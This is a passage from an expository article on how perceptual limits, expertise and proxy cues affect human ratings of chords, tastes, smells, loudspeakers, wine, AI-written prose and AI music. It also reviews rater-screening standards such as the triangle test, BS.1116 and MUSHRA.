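The amusic listeners therefore sometimes reached the usual judgment from a different cue. They used roughness as a proxy for consonance, and in the piano chords it was a fairly good one. Someone who saw only their ratings might have concluded that they heard consonance normally, if faintly. Harrison and Pearce, in their review *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, regard the conflict between the two experiments as unresolved. But both teams found that harmonicity did not influence amusic listeners' ratings, and they disagree about how much of the preference for consonant chords roughness can produce without it.

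Whether amusic people hear beating normally is also less certain than it was in 2012. In *Consonance Perception in Congenital Amusia*, Graves, Pralus and colleagues measured how much of each cue listeners needed to notice it, and amusic listeners needed more of both than controls did. Their brain responses to the two cues were nevertheless about as large overall as those of controls. This suggests that the ear and early stages of hearing pick up more than an amusic person can use in a judgement.

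People can hear harmonicity without liking it. Harrison and Pearce describe research with the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, who can perceive harmonicity and dislike beating as Western listeners do, but have no preference for harmonic sounds. A Tsimane' listener and an amusic one might therefore give the same ratings to the same harmonic and inharmonic tones. Only a separate detection test would show that the Tsimane' listener hears the difference but has no preference, while the amusic listener can't hear it.

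### Hearing music without enjoying it

Vuvan and co-authors report that many amusic people are indifferent to music and some find it irritating, but that a minority love it. Most amusic people can also recognise the emotion a piece is meant to convey.

People with the opposite condition, musical anhedonia, perceive music normally but get little or no pleasure from it. *Dissociation between Musical and Monetary Reward Responses in Specific Musical Anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues, 2014) compared three groups of ten people who had reported low, average or high enjoyment of music on a questionnaire. The researchers had checked that the low group did not have amusia. All three groups rated their pleasure while listening to music, and played a game in which quick reactions won money. Sensors recorded their heart rate and the changes in skin conductance that accompany excitement.

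People in the low group reported little pleasure from the music, and bodily measurements showed little sign of any. The measurements make it less likely that these people enjoyed music as much as anyone and merely gave low scores. They responded to the money much as the others did, so they did not have a general inability to feel pleasure.

Everyone in that group would pass a pitch test, and they would be good raters of whether a singer was flat. But they might have no preference when asked which of two songs was more enjoyable, and if the form didn't allow ties, their votes would then be meaningless. A tester would need a different test from Tom's to identify them.

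### Bitter-taste blindness

In 1931 Arthur Fox, a chemist at DuPont, spilled powdered phenylthiocarbamide (PTC) in his laboratory. A colleague complained that the dust tasted bitter, but Fox tasted nothing. Later researchers found that roughly 25 to 30% of people of European descent share his insensitivity, and that the proportion varies widely between populations. Many experimenters now use a related compound, the thyroid medicine propylthiouracil (PROP).

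Most of the variation in sensitivity to PTC comes from a single gene, TAS2R38, which codes for a bitter-taste receptor. In *Positional Cloning of the Human Quantitative Trait Locus Underlying Taste Sensitivity to Phenylthiocarbamide*, Kim, Jorgenson and colleagues (2003) found that differences in this gene accounted for 55 to 85% of the variation. They also found three places in the gene where people commonly differ, and each difference changes one amino acid in the receptor. The two most common versions of the gene are PAV, which produces a receptor that responds to PTC, and AVI, whose receptor hardly responds. People who inherit AVI from both parents are usually non-tasters.

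The same receptor responds to compounds in some vegetables. Sandell and Breslin (2006), in *Variability in a taste-receptor gene determines whether we taste toxins in food*, had 35 adults rate the bitterness of raw vegetables. People with two PAV copies rated vegetables that contain the compounds, such as watercress and turnip, 60% more bitter than people with two AVI copies did. The groups did not differ in this way on vegetables without the compounds, so the effect, as with the amusic listeners, appeared only where it was expected.

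The gene is less closely linked to what people eat than to whether they can taste PTC. Dinehart, Hayes and colleagues (2006), in *Bitter taste markers explain variability in vegetable sweetness, bitterness, and intake*, asked 110 adults to taste Brussels sprouts, kale and asparagus. Those who found PROP most bitter also tended to find the vegetables more bitter, and people who tasted more bitterness liked the vegetables less. Other factors can also affect each step. For example, a taster who grows up eating sprouts can learn to love them, and a taster can choose to drink bitter coffee every morning.

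### Boar taint

Some male pigs produce meat with an unpleasant smell, known as boar taint, which is strongest when the meat is hot. One cause is androstenone, a steroid that forms in the testes and collects in the fat. Another is skatole, which nearly everyone can smell. Farmers have traditionally prevented the taint by castrating male piglets, so producers who want to stop castrating need to know how much androstenone consumers will accept.

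Androstenone, a compound that can taint boar meat, smells of stale urine or sweat to some people and sweet or floral to others, while some smell nothing. A consumer who approves a tainted chop could therefore be insensitive to the smell or could like it, so researchers who study boar meat commonly test their tasters with androstenone before analysing their opinions of the pork. Without such a test, a panel with many insensitive members could make strongly tainted meat look acceptable.

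The inability to smell androstenone is partly genetic. Keller, Zhuang and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters odour perception*, traced some of the variation to a smell receptor called OR7D4. People with two copies of its working version, RT, found androstenone stronger and more unpleasant than did people who carried a less responsive version, WM.

*Genetic Variation of an Odorant Receptor OR7D4 and Sensory Perception of Cooked Meat Containing Androstenone* (Lunde, Egelandsdal and colleagues, 2012) tested this result with food. In the experiment, 23 people rated cooked pork with different amounts of androstenone, all within the range that occurs naturally. People with two RT copies tended to rate the meat containing androstenone less favourably than those with a WM copy. The sample was small and the result was a tendency, but the experiment connected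 a known receptor to judgements of quality in a real food.

Estimates of how many people can't smell androstenone have changed even more than those for amusia. Older studies often put the share near half, but Bremner, Mainland and colleagues (2003), in *The Prevalence of Androstenone Anosmia*, estimated only about 2 to 6% of healthy young adults. The estimates differ partly because many people who notice nothing at a low concentration can smell a higher one, so the result again depends on the tester's cutoff. For a pork producer, the useful figure is the share of customers who can smell androstenone at the concentration in the meat.

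The inability to smell a substance isn't always permanent. In *Ability to perceive androstenone can be acquired by ostensibly anosmic people*, Wysocki, Dorries and Beauchamp (1989) asked 20 people who could not smell androstenone, a compound found in some pork, to sniff it several times a day for six weeks. Ten became able to smell it. A rater who fails a test of perceptual capacity may therefore have a lasting deficit or one that exposure can remove, and a single test can't distinguish the two.

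### When "very strong" means different things

Experiments like these often compare groups by their average ratings on a scale with labels such as "weak" and "very strong". The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk, who studied PROP tasters for decades, argued that such comparisons can be invalid because people with different sensory ranges use the same words for different sensations. The labels are relative, just as a "large" mouse is smaller than a "small" elephant. Two people who both call a taste "very strong" may therefore be experiencing very different intensities, and nobody can tell this from their ratings.

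A hypothetical meter measures the strength of a sensation directly. On this meter, Nora, a non-taster, has never had a taste stronger than 50, while Tess, a taster, has had tastes as strong as 100. Each rates tastes on a ten-point scale where 10 means the strongest taste she knows. They both try a grapefruit drink and a beer, then listen to a tone.

| | Nora (non-taster) | Tess (taster) |
|---|---|---|
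| Grapefruit drink: true sensation | 40 | 80 |
| Grapefruit drink: rating | 8 | 8 |
| Beer: true sensation | 35 | 50 |
| Beer: rating | 7 | 5 |
| Tone: true sensation | 40 | 40 |
| Tone: rating on the same scale | 8 | 4 |
| Grapefruit rating divided by tone rating | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Beer rating divided by tone rating | 0.9 | 1.25 |

The grapefruit drink is twice as intense for Tess, but the ratings are identical, so they don't show the difference. The beer ratings reverse the difference, because Tess has the stronger sensation but gives the lower rating. Adding more participants would not remove the error.

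The last two rows show the remedy, called magnitude matching. Participants rate the tastes and something unrelated to taste, such as the loudness of tones, on one common scale. If the two groups hear equally well on average, a tone sounds equally loud to both, so any difference in their ratings of it must come from how they use the scale. Dividing each person's taste ratings by their tone rating removes that difference. Tess's adjusted rating of the grapefruit drink is then twice Nora's, which correctly reflects how much stronger the taste is to her.

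The correction works only if the tone is equally loud to everyone. Suppose that Tess also hears more intensely, so that the tone is a 60 for her and she rates it 6. The corrected result would then make the drink only a third stronger for her, when it is actually twice as strong. Taste researchers had this problem with an earlier standard, salt water. They reasonably assumed that a gene for bitterness wouldn't affect saltiness, then found that people who taste PROP most intensely also tend to find salt stronger. Sounds are a safer choice because there is little reason to expect hearing to vary with taste, but researchers cannot directly observe whether a tone is equally loud to two people. The method is also better suited to groups than to individuals, because hearing does differ from person to person.

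In *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* (2004), Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative. They changed the top label of a scale to "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind", so that people would judge a taste against pain, noise and bright light as well as other tastes. When 100 people used both this scale and magnitude matching, the two methods gave similar results. That agreement is reassuring, but both methods depend on sensations outside taste being comparable across the groups, and both would go wrong if they weren't. The strongest sensation a person can imagine may also depend on her experience, so someone who has passed a kidney stone could have a different upper limit from someone who hasn't. Schifferstein, in the critical review *Labeled Magnitude Scales* (2012), is sceptical of the advantages claimed for such scales.

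Ratings of quality have the same problem. If "excellent" means the best singing a person has ever enjoyed, a 4 from someone with musical anhedonia and a 4 from a devoted listener reflect very different amounts of pleasure. A paired comparison avoids this, but it doesn't record how much better the rater found the winner. For chords, McDermott and co-authors used the difference between one person's two ratings. This corrects for a habit of scoring everything high or low, but a person who uses a narrow part of the scale will still seem to have weak preferences.

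### From single chords to whole songs

Researchers screen amusic participants carefully, which helps to show that pitch perception is responsible for a result. Vuvan's laboratory, for example, excludes people who wear hearing aids, have had a brain injury or score below about the ninth percentile in reasoning or memory. But a real pool of raters can include such people, and their difficulties could combine with poor pitch hearing in ways that the experiments don't capture. Suitable participants are also scarce. The 13 amusic people whom Vuvan and co-authors describe took part in the laboratory's studies over more than a decade. In groups this small, one unusual listener can noticeably change the average, which may be one reason why the two experiments on consonance disagree.

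Marin's team also chose sounds that gave a listener who couldn't use pitch very little else to go on. The chords all lasted 1.5 seconds and had the same average intensity, and piano sounds and pure tones were never mixed in the same block of trials. A song also has words, rhythm, the texture of the voice and the volume of the drums. Marin's team cites an experiment by Gosselin, Paquette and Peretz, which found that amusic listeners judged the emotion in altered musical clips largely by tempo and timbre. They also describe earlier work in which amusic people heard normal and dissonant versions of whole melodies with an accompaniment. These listeners rated the two versions differently, though by much less than controls did.

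Such results support the prediction that the tuning of the voice should affect Tom's choice between clips A and B less than it affects Ruth's, and perhaps not at all. We can't predict which clip he will pick from an experiment designed to hold everything else constant.

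## Blind tests of experts against ordinary judges

A developer who doubts raters like Tom could hire experts instead, but experts may differ from other people in training, taste and knowledge of what other experts admire, as well as in perceptual capacity. Researchers have compared experts with ordinary judges on loudspeakers, wine, prose and music, mostly in blind tests, which hide the maker and the price. The two groups ranked the items in the same order in some of these tests and in opposite orders in others.

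### Loudspeakers: the same order with more noise

Olive (2003), in *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners*, compared 12 trained listeners with 256 untrained ones for the audio company Harman. The untrained listeners were audio retailers, marketing and sales staff, professional audio reviewers and college students. Both groups rated the same four loudspeakers. In a later account, *Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?* (2008), Olive says the listeners heard four pieces of music and used an 11-point scale. The test was double-blind, and a machine moved each speaker into the same position, because a speaker's place in the room affects its sound.

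Olive measured how well each listener discriminated with the F statistic, which compares the differences between speakers with the scatter in a listener's ratings of the same speaker:

F = (ratings per speaker × variance of the speakers' averages) / (variance of ratings of the same speaker)

Suppose Ruth rates each speaker four times, her averages are 7, 6, 4 and 3, and her ratings of any one speaker have a variance of 1. Her F is 13.3. Paul ranks the speakers in the same order and his ratings have the same variance, but his averages are 8.6, 8.3, 7.7 and 7.4. His F is only 1.2, about what random ratings would produce.

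The trained listeners' average F was 3 to 27 times as high as that of the untrained groups. In *Differences in Performances of Trained Versus Untrained Listeners* (2008), Olive gives each group's score as a percentage of the trained listeners' score: 35% for retailers, 20% for reviewers, 10% for marketing and sales staff, and 4% for students. A job title is a poor guide to ability, since the reviewers judged audio equipment for a living but scored lower than the retailers.

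Despite these differences, all the groups ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order, though the trained listeners gave lower ratings overall. Listeners preferred the loudspeakers with the flattest frequency response, which reproduced low and high notes at an even strength. Olive concludes that a company can safely use trained listeners to predict what the public will prefer.

This result is expected if untrained listeners hear the same differences less clearly and have no shared proxy cue. Brand, price and appearance might have provided one, but the blind test hid them. Olive's conclusion is less secure for people outside the audio trade, because the students were the only such group and they barely distinguished the speakers, giving all four similar, very high ratings. Olive speculates that years of listening to low-quality MP3 files had lowered their expectations, but the F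 statistic can't show whether they missed the differences or heard them and didn't mind.

### Wine and prose: when the order reverses

Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers tasted 523 wines that cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle, and called each one bad, okay, good or great. About 12% of them had some wine training, such as a sommelier course, and the researchers treated these as the experts. They scored the answers from 1 to 4 and fitted a line to each group's ratings:

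Untrained tasters: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)

Trained tasters: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the price changes the predicted rating by the same amount. The formulas predict that untrained tasters will rate a $10 wine 2.23 and a $100 wine 2.12, while trained tasters will rate them 2.10 and 2.30. The two groups' predicted ratings are equal at about $26.

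The evidence that trained and untrained tasters respond differently to price is fairly good, but the evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is weaker and statistically significant only at the 10% level. Both effects are small. Price and training together explain about half of one percent of the variation in ratings, so they are little help in choosing a bottle for a particular friend.

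Price is also an imperfect measure of quality. Goldstein and co-authors cite research showing that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raised the price of Bordeaux. If wine courses teach people to like what critics like, and critics' approval raises prices, trained tasters could prefer expensive wine even if it had no other advantage.

Many untrained tasters may be unable to tell an expensive wine from a cheap one. Goldstein and co-authors describe two experiments in which Weil gave people three glasses, two of the same wine and one of a different wine, and asked them to pick the different one. The first experiment compared a good and a bad vintage of the same wine, and the second compared a producer's reserve and regular bottlings. Tasters chose correctly 41% of the time in the first and 40% in the second, while guessing would give 33%. If a share d of tasters can detect the difference and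 the rest guess, the proportion of correct answers is d + (1 − d)/3. On that assumption, about 11.5% of tasters could detect the difference in vintage and 10% the difference in bottling.

About half of the tasters who chose correctly preferred the better wine. Goldstein and co-authors take this as a sign that even people who can tell the wines apart don't share the critics' preferences. But nearly three quarters of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Even if everyone who could taste the difference in vintage had preferred the better wine, only about 64% of the successful tasters would have preferred it. So although the experiments are good evidence that few people could tell the wines apart, they are only weak evidence of what those people liked.

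In one blind test of prose, experts and ordinary readers agreed about some AI texts and disagreed about others. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Both the writers and AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human passages with AI ones without knowing which were which. No writer judged their own work.

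Some of the AI passages came from general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received the same instructions and sample texts as the writers. Others came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works. The percentages below for the general-purpose models are approximate conversions of the paper's odds ratios.

| Question | AI text | Trained writers who chose AI | General readers who chose AI | Agreement among writers (κ) | Agreement among readers (κ) |
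|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Prompted | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Prompted | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both answers are about equally popular, a κ of 0.08 means two readers agree on roughly 54% of pairs, and a κ of 0.41 means they agree on about 70%.

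Chakrabarty and co-authors attribute the low agreement among general readers to their diverse tastes. They also argue that these readers had a distinct preference and weren't answering at random, because as a group they favoured the prompted AI's writing. But the group result doesn't show that most of the readers had a preference. AI would also have won 57% of the votes if 86% of readers had guessed and 14% had always chosen the AI passage because of some obvious feature.

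The trained writers tended to reject passages that AI-detection software rated as likely to be machine-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers were much less sensitive to these signs. All the readers had to explain their choices in two or three sentences, but none took a separate test to show whether they failed to notice the clichés or didn't mind them.

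After fine-tuning, the software flagged 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%, and both groups now preferred the AI passages to the human ones. So whether experts and ordinary readers agree depends partly on the faults in the texts they are comparing. A developer who finds that the two groups agree about one version of a system can't assume they will agree about the next.

### How consistent the experts are

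A simple way to test experts at a wine competition is to serve them the same wine more than once. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) reports such a test of 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal category. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked.

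In *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (2009), Hodgson suggested that an expert judge should reach a weighted kappa of 0.7 when scoring the same wines again. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In each of the two studies he considered, fewer than 30% of the judges would have qualified.

A judge with a good palate may still score inconsistently, because tasting 30 wines is tiring and each one can affect the taste of the next. Hodgson's results show that one judge's medal is weak evidence about a wine, but they don't show whether experts judge better than novices, because the competitions had no novice judges for comparison.

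Experts can disagree widely about whether singing is in tune, even though this should be easier to judge because an instrument can measure pitch. Michael and Gilman (2021), in *The Myth of Intonation as an Objective Measure of Singing Quality*, asked ten experienced singing teachers to rate the intonation of 75 short scales by marking a line 120 millimetres long. For 51 of the scales, the highest and lowest marks were more than 60 millimetres apart. One scale received a 24 from one teacher and a 110 from another.

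Michael and Gilman then used software to correct 16 of the scales to exact pitch and asked 16 singing teachers and choral directors to rate both versions. On average, 11 of the 16 corrected scales still scored below 80. The teachers disagreed even more than before, because only some gave higher marks to the corrected versions of bad scales. Most also gave significantly different marks when they heard a scale again.

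These teachers would presumably pass a pitch test that Tom fails, but they may still have relied on proxy cues. One singer with a wide vibrato and a trained-sounding voice was among the highest rated for intonation, even though one of her notes was 60 cents flat, or more than half a semitone. Some teachers kept giving low marks to a singer with an unsteady, untrained voice after the software had corrected her pitch. This may be partly because the instructions defined intonation to include steadiness as well as accuracy, and moving a note to the right pitch doesn't necessarily make it steady.

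The teachers ranked the singers much more consistently for overall quality than for intonation. A narrow question with a measurable answer therefore does not guarantee better ratings, even from experts. If a developer wants Ruth to judge whether clip B is in tune, testing her first on sung music with known errors would be safer than relying on her training or on a test with simple tones.

Experts in fields that don't depend on the senses can also be inconsistent. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, though the rest had moved by one point. The sample may have been tiny, since all the percentages reported for this test are multiples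 of 12.5%.

Lin and co-authors argue that disagreement between experts often reflects legitimate differences in professional judgement. This is plausible for something like innovativeness, which people can reasonably define in different ways. But experts whose own scores vary from day to day will also disagree with each other, even if they share the same standards. Researchers need to measure this inconsistency before they can tell how much of the disagreement reflects different standards.

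Asking experts to explain their standards may not help much. Lin's team tried to make a language model score proposals as each expert would. When they added each expert's stated criteria to the information about the expert's background, the model became less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts may not have been fully aware of how they reached their scores, or may have rationalised them afterwards. The model, which is small by current standards, may also have used the criteria badly. Either way, this is a problem for developers who use expert ratings as the benchmark for automatic judges.

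### Picking the winner from silent video

Chia-Jung Tsay reported in 2013 that people could identify the winners of music competitions better by watching the performers than by listening to them. *When eyes outvote ears*, a 2026 article on the effect, describes how Tsay showed participants six-second clips of the top three finalists in ten international classical competitions, mostly for piano. Guessing would pick the winner a third of the time. Professional musicians picked the winner nearly half the time from silent video, but did no better than guessing when they could hear the music.

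The participants hadn't expected this. In another of Tsay's experiments, people could choose which kind of recording to judge from and earned a bonus for correct answers. Most (58.5%) chose sound alone, and 27.4% chose sound with video, though this option reduced their bonus.

Tsay's experiments don't show that musicians can't hear quality. Tsay counted an answer as correct if it matched the jury's decision, and a jury that watches the performers may be swayed by their appearance too. Participants who judged by sight could then predict the jury's choice without knowing who played best. The finalists had also beaten many other good players, so there may have been very little difference to hear in six seconds of sound.

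Later experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on the clips. *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018) reproduced Tsay's result with a large sample. But with different videos of comparable performances, people's choices were no better than chance, and when the differences in quality were made clearer, people judged best if they could hear the music. *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* (Wilbiks and Yi, 2022) repeated a related experiment by Tsay on ensembles, and found that novices did no better than chance with sound, video or both.

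The judges' particular experience may also matter. *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators’ musical experience and auditory-visual integration*, a 2025 article on Japanese brass band competitions, reports no overall advantage for silent video. The advantage appeared only among musicians who had never played in a brass band, not among brass band players or nonmusicians. Musicians may rely on visual cues when they know enough to look for them but not enough about that kind of music to judge it by ear, but this is a guess based on the only such experiment.

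### Telling AI music from human music

Listeners' answers about whether a person or a machine made a song can be marked right or wrong, but they depend on knowledge as well as perceptual capacity. A listener may hear every detail of a song without knowing which details are typical of AI.

In *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), 308 listeners heard pairs of songs, one human and one made with Suno, a commercial music generator. When they named one of the two as the AI song, they were right 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 53% for randomly matched pairs, which is not significantly better than guessing, and 66% for pairs of similar songs. The signs of AI were probably easier to notice in similar songs because there were fewer other differences to distract listeners.

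These percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. If those count as failures, listeners identified the AI song in about a third of all answers.

Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those who had played for less than a year, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between listeners. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Formal music education didn't help, and five to ten years of it appeared to reduce accuracy. That reduction disappeared when the researchers left instrumental experience out of the calculation, because formal education and instrumental experience often go together.

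To check for attention, Figueiredo and co-authors kept only people who knew the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and recognised that it wasn't made by AI. People with amusia often have trouble recognising familiar melodies, so the check may have removed some of them along with careless participants.

*Perceiving AI in Music* (Oehler, Oldach and Zwißler, 2025), an Audio Engineering Society paper, found no such advantage for musical people. Listeners detected AI-generated songs slightly better than chance and, in a separate task, rated AI continuations of a melody lower than human ones. Their scores on the Goldsmiths Musical Sophistication Index (Gold-MSI), a questionnaire about musical training, habits and skills, had no significant effect on either task.

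This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for instrumentalists. A general score for musical sophistication can hide the effect of one kind of experience, and a nonsignificant result may only mean that the effect was too small for the experiment to detect. The studies also used different songs, and AI songs differ in how obvious their faults are.

Other experiments have found that musicians can detect AI music fairly well. *The Creative Musical Achievement of AI Systems Compared to Music Students* (Meier, Sander and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 listeners, most of whom had taken at least ten years of music lessons, on short melodies that a language model or a music student had completed. Their discrimination score, d′, averaged 1.09, which would mean about 71% correct if there were equal numbers of human and AI melodies and listeners had no bias towards either answer. The study had no untrained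 group for comparison, but it cites an experiment by Frieler and Zaddach in which jazz experts recognised AI compositions with 64.4% accuracy, against 41.7% for non-experts. Knowing the style may have helped these experts more than general musical skill would have.

The French streaming company Deezer announced a much more pessimistic figure in November 2025, saying that 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated music from human music. The polling company Ipsos had asked 9,000 people in eight countries to listen to three tracks, two by AI and one by humans, and say which were AI-generated. Deezer counted everyone who didn't get all three right as having failed.

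The 97% failure rate looks more dramatic than it is because one wrong answer out of three counted as failing. Someone who judged each track correctly 80% of the time would fail 49% of the time, and someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time. The actual failure rate was higher than that, so people were not simply guessing. Many may have assumed that all three tracks were human, an answer that would always fail. The survey is good evidence that convincing AI songs fool many people, but it doesn't show that 97% of individuals can't hear a difference.

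### Why experts and ordinary judges differ

Goldstein and co-authors ask whether wine experts acquire their taste through training, or whether people with unusual sensory abilities are more likely to take up wine. Hayes and Pickering found some support for the second explanation in *Wine Expertise Predicts Taste Phenotype* (2012). They gave 330 Canadian wine drinkers a paper disc containing the bitter compound PROP. On average, the 110 they classed as wine experts found it more bitter than the other 220.

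Sensitivity to PROP is largely inherited, so a wine course is unlikely to have caused the difference. But the groups differed only on average, and being sensitive to one bitter compound doesn't make someone a good judge of wine. High sensitivity could even make an expert's advice less useful to people who taste less bitterness than she does.

Comparing existing experts with novices can't separate selection from training, because experts have usually gone through both. Companies that train listening panels, for example, often also select the members with formal tests. Researchers could separate the two by testing a group of novices, training a randomly chosen half of them, and testing everyone again. If only the trained half improved, training would explain the improvement. Any advantage that future experts had on the first test would have to come from something other than the training.

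Researchers would also have to give every judge a detection test, using the same kind of items they rate, to find out whether perceptual capacity matters. Loudspeaker researchers have found that inconsistent listeners tend to have poorer hearing, which suggests that at least some of the noise in their ratings comes from limited capacity. A similar comparison in the wine tastings would need several odd-one-out tests per person, because many people pass a single test by luck.

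Social convention is harder to isolate. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, found that people's attitude to AI was a better predictor of how much they liked AI-generated music than the other traits they measured, including personality and musical background. They also describe an experiment by Ansani and colleagues in which people, regardless of their musical expertise, rated identical piano performances higher if they believed a human was playing. A blind test can prevent this bias by hiding who made the music, provided listeners don't guess.

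A blind test doesn't remove experts' learned tastes. The 28 writers in the experiment on AI prose came from similar programmes and judged one another's work against a machine's. They may have agreed more than general readers because they noticed more, or because their teachers taught them the same idea of good writing. Researchers could show the same passages to experienced editors of popular romance novels and ask them to mark the clichés before choosing the better passage. If the editors marked the same phrases as the writers but still preferred the AI text, they would have noticed what the writers noticed and valued it differently.

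## Tests used to screen and select raters

Food companies, broadcasters and telephone engineers have chosen people for tasting and listening panels for decades, and many of their methods are now international standards. Some of these methods test whether a person can detect a difference. Others test whether the person pays attention, gives the same score twice or agrees with the rest of the panel. A developer who borrows one needs to know what it measures, because a test of agreement could remove Inés and keep Tom.

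### Tasting panels

In Weil's wine experiments, people picked the odd glass out of three, which is a form of the triangle test. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the current rules in *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Triangle test* (2021). Assessors receive coded samples and must guess if they can't identify the odd one. The tester doesn't need to know how the products differ. ISO restricts the test to uniform products, and the test works poorly with flavours that linger in the mouth.

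The tester then counts the correct answers and, according to BSI, the British standards body, compares the count with a table that gives the number needed for a chosen risk of mistaking luck for a real difference. ISO also recommends the test for selecting and monitoring assessors. A candidate who takes it 12 times needs 8 correct answers if the tester accepts a 5% risk. Someone who only guesses will get 8 or more about 2% of the time.

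A pass mark this strict also fails some capable people. A candidate who tastes the difference in half of the trials and guesses in the rest will be right two thirds of the time on average, but has a 37% chance of scoring below 8. More trials would reduce that risk but also tire the candidate's palate.

ISO's *Sensory analysis — Selection and training of sensory assessors* (2023) covers the wider process. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the panel leader tests candidates, selects those who have reliable senses and can describe what they perceive well, and trains them. A taster with Tom's kind of deficit should fail the screening, but one with Paul's kind of gap can pass and then learn what to look for.

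### Listening for barely audible faults

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) sets the main standards for listening tests. Its *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), or BS.1116, is the standard for faults that are hard to hear, such as those left by a good music-compression system.

The listener switches freely between three versions of a recording. Version A is the original, and the listener knows it. Of the other two, one is a copy of A, called the hidden reference, and the other has passed through the system under test. The listener grades both against A, from 5.0 for an imperceptible difference to 1.0 for a very annoying one, and must give exactly one of them a 5.0. Switching is nearly instantaneous because people remember sounds poorly. The fast switching should also help listeners whose amusia comes from poor memory for pitch.

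For each trial, the researchers subtract the grade for the hidden reference from the grade for the processed version. A listener who can't tell them apart will average close to zero, and one who can will have a negative average. A t-test shows whether the average is too far below zero to be luck:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of trials)

Suppose Ruth and Tom each complete ten trials, and each rater's differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. Ruth's average difference is −0.6, which gives a t of −2.4, and Tom's is −0.1, which gives a t of −0.4. At the usual 5% level, the cut-off for ten trials is −1.83, so the researchers keep Ruth's grades and may drop Tom's.

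The ITU says it is "never justifiable" to drop people because their grades are inconsistent with the panel's average. In its example, a listener identifies the processed version every time but always grades it 1.0. Researchers should keep this listener's data, because removing it would shape the result to fit their expectations. If they distrust the results afterwards, they have to repeat the whole experiment with new listeners.

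A listener can pass the t-test by hearing a few obvious faults and guessing about the subtle ones, so ITU advises leaving easy items out of the calculation. Listeners can also pass by chance: if 100 people all guess, about five will pass at the 5% level, and researchers who analyzed only those five would conclude that they had heard a fault when none of them had. To avoid this, researchers can select listeners using recordings with known faults, then measure the system with different recordings.

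BS.1116 also leaves little room for taste. Listeners must treat any difference from the original as an impairment, so Inés would have to mark down a processed version even if she liked it better. This suits a broadcaster who wants to reproduce a recording faithfully, but a newly generated song has no original to reproduce.

ITU does not intend the results to describe the general public. In its general guidance on listening tests, ITU (2019) answers the complaint that experts are too critical by noting that some ordinary listeners become experts after long exposure to a fault. Experts can therefore indicate sooner what the public will eventually notice. This is a good argument for listeners who will learn to hear the fault, such as Paul, but not for those who never will.

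### Larger faults and the MUSHRA test

When faults are easy to hear, the listener mainly has to decide which are worse. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes a test for this called MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". The listener can compare up to 12 versions of a recording and scores each from 0 to 100. One is a hidden copy of the original, and two are anchors, which researchers have degraded by removing the high frequencies. The low anchor keeps only frequencies below 3.5 kilohertz, and the mid-range anchor keeps only those below 7 kilohertz.

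Researchers exclude a listener who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings, or who scores the mid-range anchor above 90 on more than 15%. In a test with ten recordings, two such scores are enough to exclude a listener. Scores on a recording don't count against a listener if more than a quarter of the listeners score its mid-range anchor above 90, since the filter may not have damaged that recording noticeably.

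Someone like Tom could easily pass, because the anchors sound muffled and a person can hear muffling without hearing that a singer is flat. To screen for pitch hearing, a developer would have to add an anchor with a tuning error.

ITU also wants only experienced listeners in the final analysis. ITU's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014) offers software that tests for experience by having people rate the same items more than once. The software measures discrimination with an F statistic much like Olive's, and reliability by how close the repeated ratings are. It then shuffles the ratings many times to estimate how well random answers would score. Researchers exclude anyone who does no better than that on either measure. The software also reports each person's agreement with the panel, but researchers don't use this to decide whom to exclude.

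A rater who follows a proxy cue can get a passing score on both measures. If one system's output is always louder and Tom rates by loudness, his ratings will separate it from the others every time.

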